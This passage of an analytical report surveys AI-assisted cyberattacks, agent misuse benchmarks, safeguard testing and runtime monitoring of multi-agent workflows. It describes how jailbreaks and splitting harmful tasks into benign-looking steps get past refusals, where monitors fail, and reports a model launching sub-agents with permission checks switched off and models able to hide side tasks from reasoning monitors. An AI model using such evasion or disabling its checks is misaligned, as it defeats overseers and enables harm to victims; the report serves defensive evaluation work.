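The ransomware attack comes closest to a generated workflow, because the agent repeatedly changed its approach after seeing the results. The operator may still have given it a detailed plan, but Sysdig could not check this because it had only the agent's actions, not the operator's instructions. Similarly, CyberStrikeAI divided work among 44 agents, but if the program's developers fixed the agents' roles and the order of the stages, much of the plan came from people.

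Later cases divided the work between people and AI much as the 2025 espionage campaign did. In several of the operations that Anthropic reported in September 2026, multi-agent systems carried out the break-in and the theft, while people mainly chose targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen, according to The Pioneer's *Anthropic foils AI misuse for cyber, bio threats* (2026). People have usually kept the decisions about whom to attack and what the results are worth, and automation has gone furthest in the technical steps between them.

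None of the published accounts identifies a beginner who succeeded because of a generated workflow. The attackers' skill is unknown in several cases, and where investigators could judge it, the attackers were often experienced. There is stronger evidence that automation helps people attack faster and more often. But the reported time savings may be exaggerated, because investigators compare an AI-assisted attack with typical earlier ones, which may have involved better-defended victims or less skilled attackers.

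Uplift is harder to measure in a real attack than in a trial, because an investigator can time the attack but has to guess how long the same person would have taken without AI. Anthropic tries to assess uplift by asking how AI affected an operation's speed, scale and depth.

### The attacks nobody detected

All of these cases were detected, so they may not represent AI-assisted attacks in general. Anthropic noticed one campaign because of its sustained activity, and TrendAI found servers that careless attackers had left exposed. More careful attackers are less likely to appear in such reports.

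Recorded attacks may exaggerate how common agentic frameworks are, since current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, according to the NCSC. Suppose noisy frameworks carry out 100 attacks and quiet, human-led teams carry out another 100. If defenders detect 80 of the first group and 20 of the second, frameworks will account for 80% of known attacks but only half of all attacks. If future frameworks become quieter, the number of known attacks could fall even while the true number rises.

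Growing awareness can also increase the number of recorded attacks. After CrowdStrike linked Artex to attacks in South Korea, investigators elsewhere knew what to look for, and some may have found signs of it in break-ins they would previously have called ordinary hacking. This could explain part of the rise since September but is unlikely to explain all of it, because the NCSC, the FBI, CERT-In and several private investigators all reported within about two months that attackers were using such frameworks.

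Individual case reports are even more selective, because companies choose which attacks to describe. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases for its September 2026 report, and that they are not typical. A broader Anthropic study covers 832 accounts that the company banned over a year for cyber-related misuse, but it includes only the accounts Anthropic caught. Anthropic's cases also exclude anyone who ran an open-weight model on their own computer.

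### What security firms stand to gain

Most of the detailed accounts come from companies that sell protection against attacks. They have the best access to the evidence, but they benefit when customers believe the threat is new and serious. On the day Google published its November report, it released a companion piece, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), which promotes a Google product for defending against such attacks. Cisco Talos ends its account of n8n with an invitation to try Cisco's email security service. Anthropic's position is more mixed, because in its report on the espionage campaign it publicises misuse of its own product but also argues that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence.

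Claims that an attack is the "first" of its kind deserve particular caution, because they attract publicity and depend on definitions. Sysdig calls its case the first agentic ransomware, even though a person chose the victim and set up the servers. Expel, a rival firm, responded in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) by advising readers to consider the wider context.

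Findings from companies with a commercial interest can still be true, and outsiders can check some more easily than others. Sysdig published parts of the attacker's code with exact times, so other specialists can judge whether a model probably wrote it. Anthropic named no victims in its 2025 report and published no technical records of the attack, so readers must rely more on the company's word. Government agencies and competing firms in several countries have reported the use of Artex, so the evidence about it does not depend on any single company.

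### What a count of exploited flaws could show

Another way to judge the threat would be to track the share of known software flaws that attackers exploit. The number of exploited flaws could grow even if that share stayed steady, so a steady share would not rule out that AI had made attackers more dangerous.

If attackers exploited 1% of 50,000 known flaws in one year and 1% of 100,000 in the next, the number of exploited flaws would double from 500 to 1,000 while the share stayed the same. A steady share would be evidence against the fear that attackers will use AI to exploit a much larger fraction of newly discovered flaws. That conclusion would be provisional, because attackers may not exploit a flaw until long after its discovery.

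Such a percentage also measures flaws rather than attacks, so an attacker who uses one flaw against 10,000 organisations adds no more to it than one who uses it once. It excludes break-ins that need no software flaw, such as the theft from the Japanese mapping server with a default password. The June ransomware agent relied partly on a weakness that had been public since 2021. If automation mainly lets people try old weaknesses against many more targets, as the NCSC's findings suggest, the share of new flaws that attackers exploit could stay the same while the number of victims grew.

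## Testing agents and safeguards before release

Before releasing a model, developers usually test whether it refuses harmful requests. If they test one request at a time, they can miss an attack like the 2025 espionage campaign, in which each small task looked legitimate on its own. Developers therefore also test agents on complete tasks and have experts try to get past the safeguards.

### Harm spread over ordinary steps

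The designer of a generated workflow needs to know the goal, but the executor of a single step may receive only its own instruction and the output of an earlier step. In the hospital example from the first section, the executor that collects staff names from a public web page would get the same instruction that a recruiter might give. *AGENTGUARD* (Chen and Cong, 2025) compares the problem to malicious software, which can do damage through a series of system calls that each look harmless.

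Testing either model alone can therefore mislead. An executor that receives one ordinary step at a time will refuse very few steps, and it should, because refusing them would also turn away legitimate users such as the recruiter. A designer that receives the whole goal may refuse it, but the executor's developer learns nothing from that refusal about workflows planned by someone else's designer. Users of a system such as FlowSteer can replace the executor, so they may run a pair that nobody has tested together. To find out what that pair would do, testers would have to run the complete workflow and record refusals and results at every step.

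Published benchmarks mostly stop short of this. They give the whole request to one agent, which does both the planning and the work.

### How a harmful-task benchmark works

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) is an early benchmark of this kind. It has 110 openly malicious tasks written by hand, ten in each of 11 categories such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime, and 440 versions made by adding hints or leaving out details. Each task requires two to eight imitation tools. The email tool, for example, returns a confirmation but sends nothing.

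In one task, the user tells the agent to find a supplier of fake passports and order one by email. A scoring program checks whether the agent used the three necessary tools, used them in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model judges only whether the email orders the passport. An agent that passes some of the checks gets partial credit. Another judge looks for refusals in all the agent's messages, because an agent may use several tools before it refuses.

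This scoring distinguishes between agents that refuse a harmful task, attempt it but fail partway, and complete it. Each task also has a harmless version, such as emailing a consulate about a lost passport, to show how well the agent does similar work when it has no reason to refuse.

The researchers ran the tasks as written and again with a jailbreak, a prompt meant to overcome refusals. All figures are percentages.

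| Model | Refused, direct request | Harm score, direct request | Refused, with jailbreak | Harm score, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2 | 13.5 | 16.7 | 68.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.5 | 15.7 | 3.5 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | 48.9 | 48.4 | 13.6 | 72.7 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1 | 82.2 | 0.0 | 80.5 |

These models are now obsolete, but the way the scores break down is still useful. The harm score is roughly

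$$H \approx (1 - r)\,h$$

where $r$ is the share of tasks the agent refused and $h$ is its average score on the rest. With the jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the tasks it did not refuse, almost the same as the 82% it scored on the harmless twins. The jailbreak had removed most of its refusals without making it less capable.

Two models can have the same harm score for different reasons. A model that refuses half the tasks and scores 80% on the rest has a harm score of 40%, and so does one that refuses 20% of the tasks and scores 50% on the rest. If both became fully capable but refused as often as before, the first model's score would rise to 50% and the second's to 80%. A developer who looks only at the combined score will miss this difference.

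### Concealed intent and longer tasks

AgentHarm's tasks are explicit about their harmful purpose, which a real offender might hide. *How Brittle is Agent Safety* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) varied how well a request hid its purpose and how many steps the task took. It used three levels of each, making nine groups with 375 harmful tasks in total, and added 60 harmless tasks. A language model wrote the tasks and six experts reviewed them. The 53 simulated tools were general tools such as web search, so an agent had to judge from the context whether using one would do harm.

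Eight models attempted the tasks in two conditions. In one they chose their own tools, and in the other the researchers supplied the right tool for each step. Ma and colleagues also measured how far the harm went:

$$\text{harm progression} = \frac{\text{harmful steps the agent carried out}}{\text{harmful steps in the task}}$$

An agent that carried out three of a task's four harmful steps would score 0.75. The table shows four of the models.

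| Model | Refused when choosing tools | Refused when given tools | Refusals made after starting work | Harm progression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 91% | 75% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 74% | 94% | 3% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 78% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27% | 70% | 4% | 0.69 |

Concealing the purpose reduced refusals in almost every comparison. Task length had no consistent effect, and some models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, refused more of the longest tasks than of the shortest. Ma and colleagues think these models failed to plan the longer tasks, and that the failures looked like refusals. If so, a more capable version might complete tasks that the tested version appeared to refuse.

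All eight models refused more often when the researchers supplied the tools than when the models chose their own. Ma and colleagues conclude that the effort of planning weakens a model's safety training. But the supplied tools may also have made the purpose of the task clearer, and some of the extra refusals were mistakes. GPT-5 refused 5 of the 60 harmless tasks when it chose its own tools and 11 when the researchers supplied them.

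GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct refused about the same share of tasks, but GPT-5 usually did so after starting work and carried out fewer of the harmful steps. This is some evidence that an agent limits harm by continuing to check what it is doing. But the two models differ in many other ways, and most of the variation in harm progression among the eight models corresponds to how often they refused at all.

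Before each model began, the researchers also asked it whether the harmful tasks could cause harm. The models put the probability above 99%. They therefore carried out many tasks that they could recognise as harmful when asked. Asking first might prevent some misuse, but the question makes models more suspicious, and the researchers asked it only about the harmful tasks. Asking would help even less with an executor that receives only one ordinary step.

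### Tests built around a company's own tools

AgentHarm has no tasks for the particular tools that a bank's customer-service agent uses to look up accounts and make payments. *Agent vs. Agent* (Kulkarni, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes software that builds tests for whatever tools an agent has. The software turns descriptions of the tools into working imitations. A language model then invents harmful tasks that an agent could carry out with them and writes a scoring program for each task. The experiment used 174 imitation tools and produced 71 tasks, which needed an average of 5.75 tool calls, compared with 3.7 in AgentHarm.

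A second agent studies each failed attempt and rewrites the request. The five models tested refused 94% to 98% of the original requests. After two rewrites, GPT-4o refused 39% and GPT-4.1 refused 64%, while the other three still refused 76% to 80%. Once a model stopped refusing, its average score was between 0.59 and 0.74 out of 1.

Kulkarni and colleagues found that successful rewrites turned an openly harmful request into sub-tasks that looked benign. Models that refused the original request would carry out the sub-tasks, a weakness that testing single requests does not reveal. The scores may overstate the problem, because a rewritten request could be less harmful than the original without the scoring program detecting the difference.

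When the researchers ran the same program on AgentHarm's tasks, the first two rewrites raised GPT-4o's harm score by 0.29 and 0.08, and the sixth raised it by only 0.01. A company with a small budget could therefore find most of the weaknesses that this method can reveal.

Chen and Cong search directly for dangerous combinations of tools. The agent's own planning model lists combinations that could do harm and runs them in a closed environment to confirm that they do. Another model then writes restrictions to block them, and the tests run again. On the one coding agent they tried, the planning model usually produced working tests, but very few of the restrictions worked because they were written in a form the computer could not apply.

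### From a score to a release decision

To decide from a harm score whether to release a model, a developer needs a threshold, preferably one set before anyone has seen the results. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, propose such a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Most of the researchers worked at Amazon at the time of the study, and they applied the threshold to a model before its release.

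The framework first defines the users as people with a little relevant education, such as one college course, but no degree in the field. It then defines the threat, which in most of the study was an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Participants wrote plans covering several stages, from obtaining materials to avoiding detection, but did not carry them out. The paper reports 527 red teams, or people who played the attacker, although its group sizes add up to 531.

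Two groups planned with only a search engine. One stopped there, and the other revised its plans with the model on a second day. A third group used the model from the start. Experts who did not know which plans involved the model rated each plan's accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

These groups allow two comparisons. Comparing plans written with the model to plans written with a search engine shows how much the model helps someone start from nothing. Comparing the first group's plans before and after revision shows how much the model helps improve an existing plan. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from spending another day on it.

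The model provides material uplift if at least one measure improves in both comparisons. Each improvement must be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and must be at least 10% of the measure's range. To exceed the overall threshold, the model must also meet three supporting criteria. Experts must rate its instruction as expert-level in at least 10% of cases, more than 70% of cases must contain technical instructions, and the estimated chances of success must exceed levels based on past attacks.

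| Domain | Cases with expert-level instruction | Material uplift | Chances of success above the set levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No | For mass casualties only |
| Biological | 19% | No | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No | No |

The model gave technical instructions in at least 96% of cases in every domain. Expert-level instruction was almost equally common in the chemical and radiological domains, but only the radiological results met the test for material uplift. A developer who measured only answer quality would have missed this difference.

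In response, Amazon updated its content filters and trained the model against the radiological uses the study had identified. When the researchers retested the model, it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

The rule is better at preventing false alarms than at catching every danger. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time, well below the 95% that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. The 10% requirement is also hard to meet when success is unlikely. An increase from 3% to 9% would triple the expected harm from a given number of attempts, but it is only six percentage points. A measure such as accuracy might still reveal the improvement, but the success estimate alone would not.

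The study also tested only how well the model helped people write plans. No agent carried out any of the work, so the results provide little evidence about what a generated workflow would add.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an exercise in which 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished a difficult scientific task within 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision that the model had not reached the company's next biological threshold, but objects that nobody outside the company can tell what result would have reached it. Gupta and colleagues' rule has faults, but readers can check whether it was followed.

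### What a recent system card reports

A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes three tests of deliberate misuse by agents. The two names refer to the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Anthropic ran the three tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products.

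In the coding test, the model ran as a Claude Code agent and received each of 61 harmful requests ten times. It refused in 90.3% of the 610 runs, leaving about 59 without a refusal. It also helped with 98.4% of a matching set of permitted requests. In a test of agents that operate a computer, it refused 96 of 112 harmful tasks. Both tests measured refusals, not how much harm the agent would have done.

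The third test did measure completion. Anthropic used a version of the model with reduced safety training and had it run a deceptive political campaign on imitation social media platforms over several simulated weeks. The platforms banned accounts and limited posting, so the agent had to recover from setbacks. Its median scores in two scenarios were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 24 and 23.5 for Mythos 5. The normal version refused both scenarios.

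These scores fall in the range for Anthropic's higher threshold for harmful manipulation, which describes a model that can run such campaigns from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive. The model was close to the test's maximum score, and Claude simulated its targets, so it is unclear whether real people would have believed it. This uncertainty is a good reason to doubt that the model could persuade people, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could organise a campaign. The case for releasing the model therefore depended heavily on its refusals and safeguards.

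### Testing the safeguards

Safeguards can fail by letting harmful requests through or by blocking harmless ones, so developers have to test for both. Anthropic handled this in June by releasing Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with an older model answering requests on some sensitive topics, and giving a small group of vetted organisations access to Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions. Anthropic reports that the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The company kept this division in its November release (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

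Claude Fable 5's June safeguards blocked too much legitimate biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut these blocks by about 85% in August while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Tests of the June safeguards would not show how well the August ones worked.

Developers look for harmful requests that get past the safeguards by having experts try to misuse the system. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1. Such a result is more reassuring the harder people tried to find one. If testers made 300 independent attempts and all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, someone making 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because testers learn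 from their failures, so the number of attempts is only a rough guide to how thorough the testing was.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) recommends a process for using such tests to decide whether safeguards are adequate. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to reassess them after release, and explains why all this is sufficient.

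That explanation can be a structured safety argument, often called a safety case, which divides a broad conclusion into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) structures its argument about misalignment this way. It makes eight numbered claims, including that the company has considered the right threats, and lists ways the argument could be wrong.

A similar argument about misuse might be that the model refuses 90% of harmful tasks, filters stop 90% of the rest, and investigators catch 90% of what remains, so only one harmful task in 1,000 would succeed. This calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which is easier to notice when the argument is written down. But a harmful task made of ordinary-looking steps could get past all of them for the same reason, so the true figure might be much closer to one in ten.

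### Whether simulations exaggerate harm

Critics can object that these tests overstate how dangerous agents are. Andriushchenko and colleagues accept that imitation tools make their tasks easier and less realistic, and describe the tasks as proxies for harm. An imitation bank, for example, doesn't flag suspicious activity. A high completion score therefore shows that an agent can use the tools in a sensible order, but not that it could defraud anyone.

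Simulations can also underestimate harm. In AgentHarm, the user sends one message and never replies, while a real offender could correct the agent or try again. When the researchers ran each jailbroken task five times and kept the best result, GPT-4o's average score rose from 70.7% to 83.7%. They also used a basic agent and suspected that better supporting software could raise the scores, and a generated workflow might provide that software.

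Refusal rates depend less on how realistic the tools are, because an agent can decide to refuse before it knows whether the tools work. The rates could still be misleading if a model recognises the test and behaves better than usual. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its risk assessment. The results are most useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same tasks, since many of the distortions affect both.

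### When the tools change

Tests also become outdated as agents gain new tools. The 174 tools in Kulkarni and colleagues' experiment allow about 5.2 million sequences of three different tools, and adding one tool creates about 90,000 more. Most would be harmless or useless, but nobody could write tests by hand for all the rest.

Automatic methods can keep up better. *SIRAJ* (2025) generates tests for any agent from its definition, so the company could run it again after every change. It covered 2 to 2.5 times as many kinds of harmful outcome and sequences of tool use. Mao, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agent*, point out that benchmarks record which attacks succeeded but not the conditions that made them possible. Their system uses one agent to investigate those conditions in another, so the findings can remain useful after the original attack stops working.

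Old attacks can also make a new model look safer than it is. The security firm Gray Swan has a benchmark that tests whether outsiders can hijack agents, using attacks from public competitions. Anthropic notes that the models used in those competitions usually do worse on the benchmark, because people tailored many of the attacks to them. In its own hijacking tests, Anthropic also uses attackers that adapt to the model's responses. Tests of misuse need the same approach, since a determined user will adapt too.

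A company can repeat its tests whenever it adds a tool to its own product, but it cannot do so for workflow software that a customer writes after the release. The developer of an open-weight model may never learn that such software exists.

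## Monitoring a single workflow as it runs

A company can monitor a workflow that runs on its own servers, even though it cannot test the workflow before a customer designs it. In the hospital scheme from the first section, for example, a workflow tricks staff into giving up their passwords. A monitor could check that workflow at five points.

| Checkpoint | What a monitor can read | What it can stop | Delay and cost |
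|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The goal, as the user words it | The whole run | One short check |
| Plan | All the steps and the links between them | The whole run or a single step | One check each time the plan changes |
| Tool action | One action, and sometimes what led up to it | That action and later ones | A pause before each action |
| Messages between agents | Instructions and results that agents pass on | The next agent's work | One check per message |
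| Finished trace | Everything the workflow did | Only later runs | No delay, but a long record to read |

### Requests and answers

The scheme is easiest to stop at the request, because nothing has happened yet. The company can run a safety classifier on each request before the model answers, and another on the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers worked this way. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI hardware, these classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

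A classifier that checks an answer without the request can miss harmful content. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced separate classifiers for requests and answers with one that reads both together. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 to the new one. That is about half the rate, though two cases are too few for a precise comparison. The new classifier cost 50% more to run.

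To reduce the cost, the researchers had a cheaper classifier read everything and pass on only the suspicious exchanges, about 10% of them. The cheap classifier cost about a third as much per exchange as the expensive one, so screening 100 exchanges cost about as much as running the expensive classifier 43 times (100/3 + 10). The final version replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the model already produces while it writes. This version cost 40 times less than the first combined classifier and flagged 0.05% of real traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes several other studies that use probes to screen exchanges for a more expensive classifier. The weakness of this arrangement, as *Exstill* points out, is that the better classifier never reads the exchanges that the cheap one fails to flag.

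Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a detailed answer is dangerous in itself. The hospital request is harder to judge because the sender could claim to be running an authorised security exercise, as the 2025 espionage group did, and a classifier cannot check whether the hospital agreed. Anthropic reports in its September system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5.

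Making a model more suspicious can also make it refuse legitimate requests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

### What the plan reveals

A generated workflow breaks the hospital scheme into steps: collect names, write messages, send them, store the replies, and log in with the passwords. A recruiter's workflow could share the first four steps. The hospital scheme differs because it enters what the recipients wrote into someone else's login page, and a monitor that reads one step at a time may miss that connection between the steps.

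Even without such a link, several weak clues can add up. Let $M$ mean that a run is malicious, $H$ that it is harmless, and $s_1, \dots, s_k$ be the steps in its plan. If the steps occur independently within each group, then

$$\frac{P(M \mid s_1, \dots, s_k)}{P(H \mid s_1, \dots, s_k)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(H)} \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(s_i \mid M)}{P(s_i \mid H)}$$

Suppose one run in 10,000 is malicious, and each of four steps is three times as common in malicious runs as in harmless ones. Finding one of these steps raises the chance of misuse to about 3 in 10,000, and finding all four raises it to about 80 in 10,000. The real increase would probably be smaller, because collecting names and writing to people often go together in harmless work too.

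Some experimental evidence suggests that context helps monitors detect misuse. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* used harmful tasks that had been split into ordinary-looking requests, typically seven per task. The researchers set each monitor to flag no more than 10% of harmless conversations. A monitor that read only the agent's current message flagged 78% of harmful conversations, while one that read the whole conversation so far flagged 96%. This is only indirect evidence for having monitors read a workflow's plan, because the experiment did not compare reading plans with reading individual steps.

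The manager model in Koh and colleagues' system revises its plan as results come in, so a monitor that read only the first version would miss a harmful step added later. Checking every version need not take much work, because the manager was limited to ten planning actions in the main experiments, while the agents could take about 200 actions in a long run.

Reading the plan alone can miss misuse. A step labelled "write to staff" could produce an invitation to a training day or a message meant to deceive them, and a monitor would have to read the message to tell which.

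### Limits on tools and checks on actions

A company can limit what a workflow's tools can do, which prevents some harm without requiring the company to judge anyone's purpose. A workflow with no email tool cannot send the hospital messages, and one limited to 20 emails a day will reach fewer victims. Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, because the model might bypass them. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 found very rare cases in which the model started other agents with their permission checks switched off, apparently to finish the user's task.

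Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that combines limits with checks on individual actions. Claude Code can read files without a check because reading changes nothing. It can also edit files in the project folder, where the user can review the changes. A classifier checks every other action before it runs, including commands, web requests and the creation of other agents.

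The classifier works in two stages. A quick first stage flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, nearly all of them harmless. It missed 6.6% of a set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. The second stage reconsiders each flagged action more carefully. It reduced false alarms to 0.4% of actions but raised the share of missed actions to 17%, or about nine of the 52.

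A false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action is higher than it sounds. If errors were independent, a run of 100 harmless actions would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm:

$$1 - (1 - 0.004)^{100} \approx 0.33$$

Claude Code therefore blocks an action that raises an alarm but lets the agent continue and look for a safer way. It turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At one company that uses the system, about 10% of sessions included a block.

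This classifier is designed mainly to catch agents that exceed their instructions, so it treats a clear request from the user as a reason to allow an action. A monitor meant to prevent misuse must also judge the request.

### The study of computer-using agents

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how often agents carry out harmful tasks on a computer and how often monitors detect them. Its benchmark, CUAHarm, has 104 tasks. Half require the agent to do harm by operating a computer, such as by disabling a firewall, stealing passwords, altering company records or deleting logs. The other half are common malicious prompts that a chatbot could answer in text, such as a request for a fake news story.

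The agents worked on a real operating system, isolated from the outside world, and had up to 15 steps for each task. A program then checked the computer for whether the harm had occurred, so an agent could not score just by claiming success. Nine models attempted each task once by typing commands, and also attempted the computer tasks using a mouse, keyboard and screenshots. The table gives percentages of the 52 computer tasks.

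| Model | Completed with commands | Refused with commands | Completed with mouse and screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90 | 2 | 88 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85 | 0 | 40 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 81 | 2 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65 | 10 | 17 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 31 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 29 | 0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 54 | 44 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52 | 37 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | 42 | 56 | 21 |

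GPT-5 had the lowest completion rate with commands because it refused so often; it completed 22 of the 23 tasks it did not refuse. Tian and colleagues also gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet harmless versions of the computer tasks. It refused none of them and completed 83%, so refusals rather than lack of skill explain much of its lower score on the harmful versions.

Most models also refused fewer of the common malicious prompts as agents than as chatbots. Claude 4 Sonnet refused 96% as a chatbot and 79% as an agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, refusing 71% as a chatbot and 83% as an agent.

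The researchers then had four models monitor the agents step by step. In one condition, the monitor read the user's instruction, the agent's written reasoning and its actions. In the other, it read only the actions. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that each monitor caught, averaged over the nine agents.

| Monitor | Computer tasks, with instruction and reasoning | Computer tasks, actions only | Common malicious prompts, with instruction and reasoning |
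|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81 | 69 | 94 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78 | 65 | 96 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 76 | 68 | 94 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72 | 58 | 91 |

On average, the monitors caught 77% of harmful computer tasks with the extra information and 65% without it. A single command often doesn't make its purpose clear. Copying a folder of photographs, for example, could be part of a backup or a theft. But the reasoning occasionally misled the monitor. In one case, a monitor that read it mistook a deliberate attempt to overheat a processor for a routine test, while the monitor that read only the actions recognised the harm.

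When the monitors received the written reasoning, they also received the instruction, and many instructions stated the harmful purpose, so the 12-point difference does not measure the value of the reasoning alone. The actions-only condition also leaves out tasks that agents refused at once, because there were no actions to monitor.

A more serious limitation is that Tian and colleagues tested the monitors only on harmful tasks. A monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%, so GPT-4o may have come first partly because it was readier to flag any task, harmful or not.

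Newer agents' reasoning may be less informative. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling the content of its written reasoning and at finishing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is also harder to monitor through its reasoning under some adversarial conditions, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). These findings mainly concern models that might conceal their own aims. An agent carrying out a criminal's request may have no reason to hide it, but a monitor that relies on candid reasoning could still become less reliable.

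Companies nevertheless continue to use the reasoning. OpenAI monitors the complete records of its internal use of Astra, including the written reasoning.

### Messages between agents

When several agents share the work, the instructions they exchange are another source of evidence. In the hospital scheme, the manager might tell one agent to write a message and another to send it to a list of names. A monitor that reads both instructions can connect the message with its recipients.

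Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, tested a monitor of this kind. They built five groups of agents, for travel planning, personal assistance, financial journalism, programming and debate, and chose 238 harmful actions for an attacker to bring about. In each run, one corrupt agent had to persuade another agent to perform the harmful action, because it could not do so itself. Depending on the model, some agent in the group could bring about 40% to 82% of the actions this way.

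The researchers then added a "guardian agent" that read every message and ended the run if it detected an agent acting against the group. This cut the attackers' success rate by 27% to 63% across the four models tested. For GPT-4.1, which had the smallest reduction, a success rate of 76% would fall to about 55%. The quality of the agents' plans on harmless tasks did not change significantly, but the researchers did not report how often the guardian stopped harmless runs.

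Misuse may be harder for such a guardian to detect. In the hospital scheme, no agent works against the others, so the guardian would have to recognise that their shared goal is harmful.

Handovers can also hide the origin of a task. An agent treats a manager model's instruction as though it came from the user, so a monitor watching only that agent may treat the instruction as authorised by the user. Anthropic's Claude Code classifier therefore checks the instruction before the handover, when the classifier can still block it. The classifier also reads the receiving agent's full action history when the work comes back, but then it only attaches a warning.

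### Approval by a person

*WISE-Flow* and *Multi-Agent Computer Use* recommend human approval of irreversible actions. This works only if people read what they approve, and those who approve many actions tend to stop reading them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a programming task with an agent. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

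The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users would. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the classifier the default. But real users seem inattentive too, since they approve 97% of individual requests in Claude Code. They reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections are probably about the plan's quality, not its safety, but the higher rate suggests that people examine a plan more closely than a single command.

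Asking for approval only before irreversible actions would reduce the number of requests. This might not be enough by itself, because testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

Professional developers don't watch agents closely either. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of whom were experienced and 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result, but rarely followed the agent as it worked. When reviewing the result, many treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done. This saves time, but a reviewer would miss any harmful action that was not in the plan. The developers may have felt little need to watch because they usually gave agents small tasks, so people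 who run long workflows might behave differently.

For misuse, the larger problem is that the person giving approval may be the one misusing the workflow. The user behind the hospital scheme would approve every email. Approval can prevent that kind of harm only if it comes from someone else, such as the user's employer or a reviewer at the company that runs the service.

### When the alarm comes

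A check that runs before an action can prevent it, but the user has to wait. To reduce the delay, OpenAI sometimes runs its more thorough safety model alongside the work instead of before it, according to *Exstill*. The model may then finish its check after the action has happened. OpenAI also combines refusals and classifiers with detection after the event.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* tests the timing of alarms, giving a monitor credit only if its first alarm comes after the agent commits to something harmful and no later than the step that achieves the overall goal. In one of its traces, an agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and forwards the stolen data at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would be too early, and one at message 71 would be too late.

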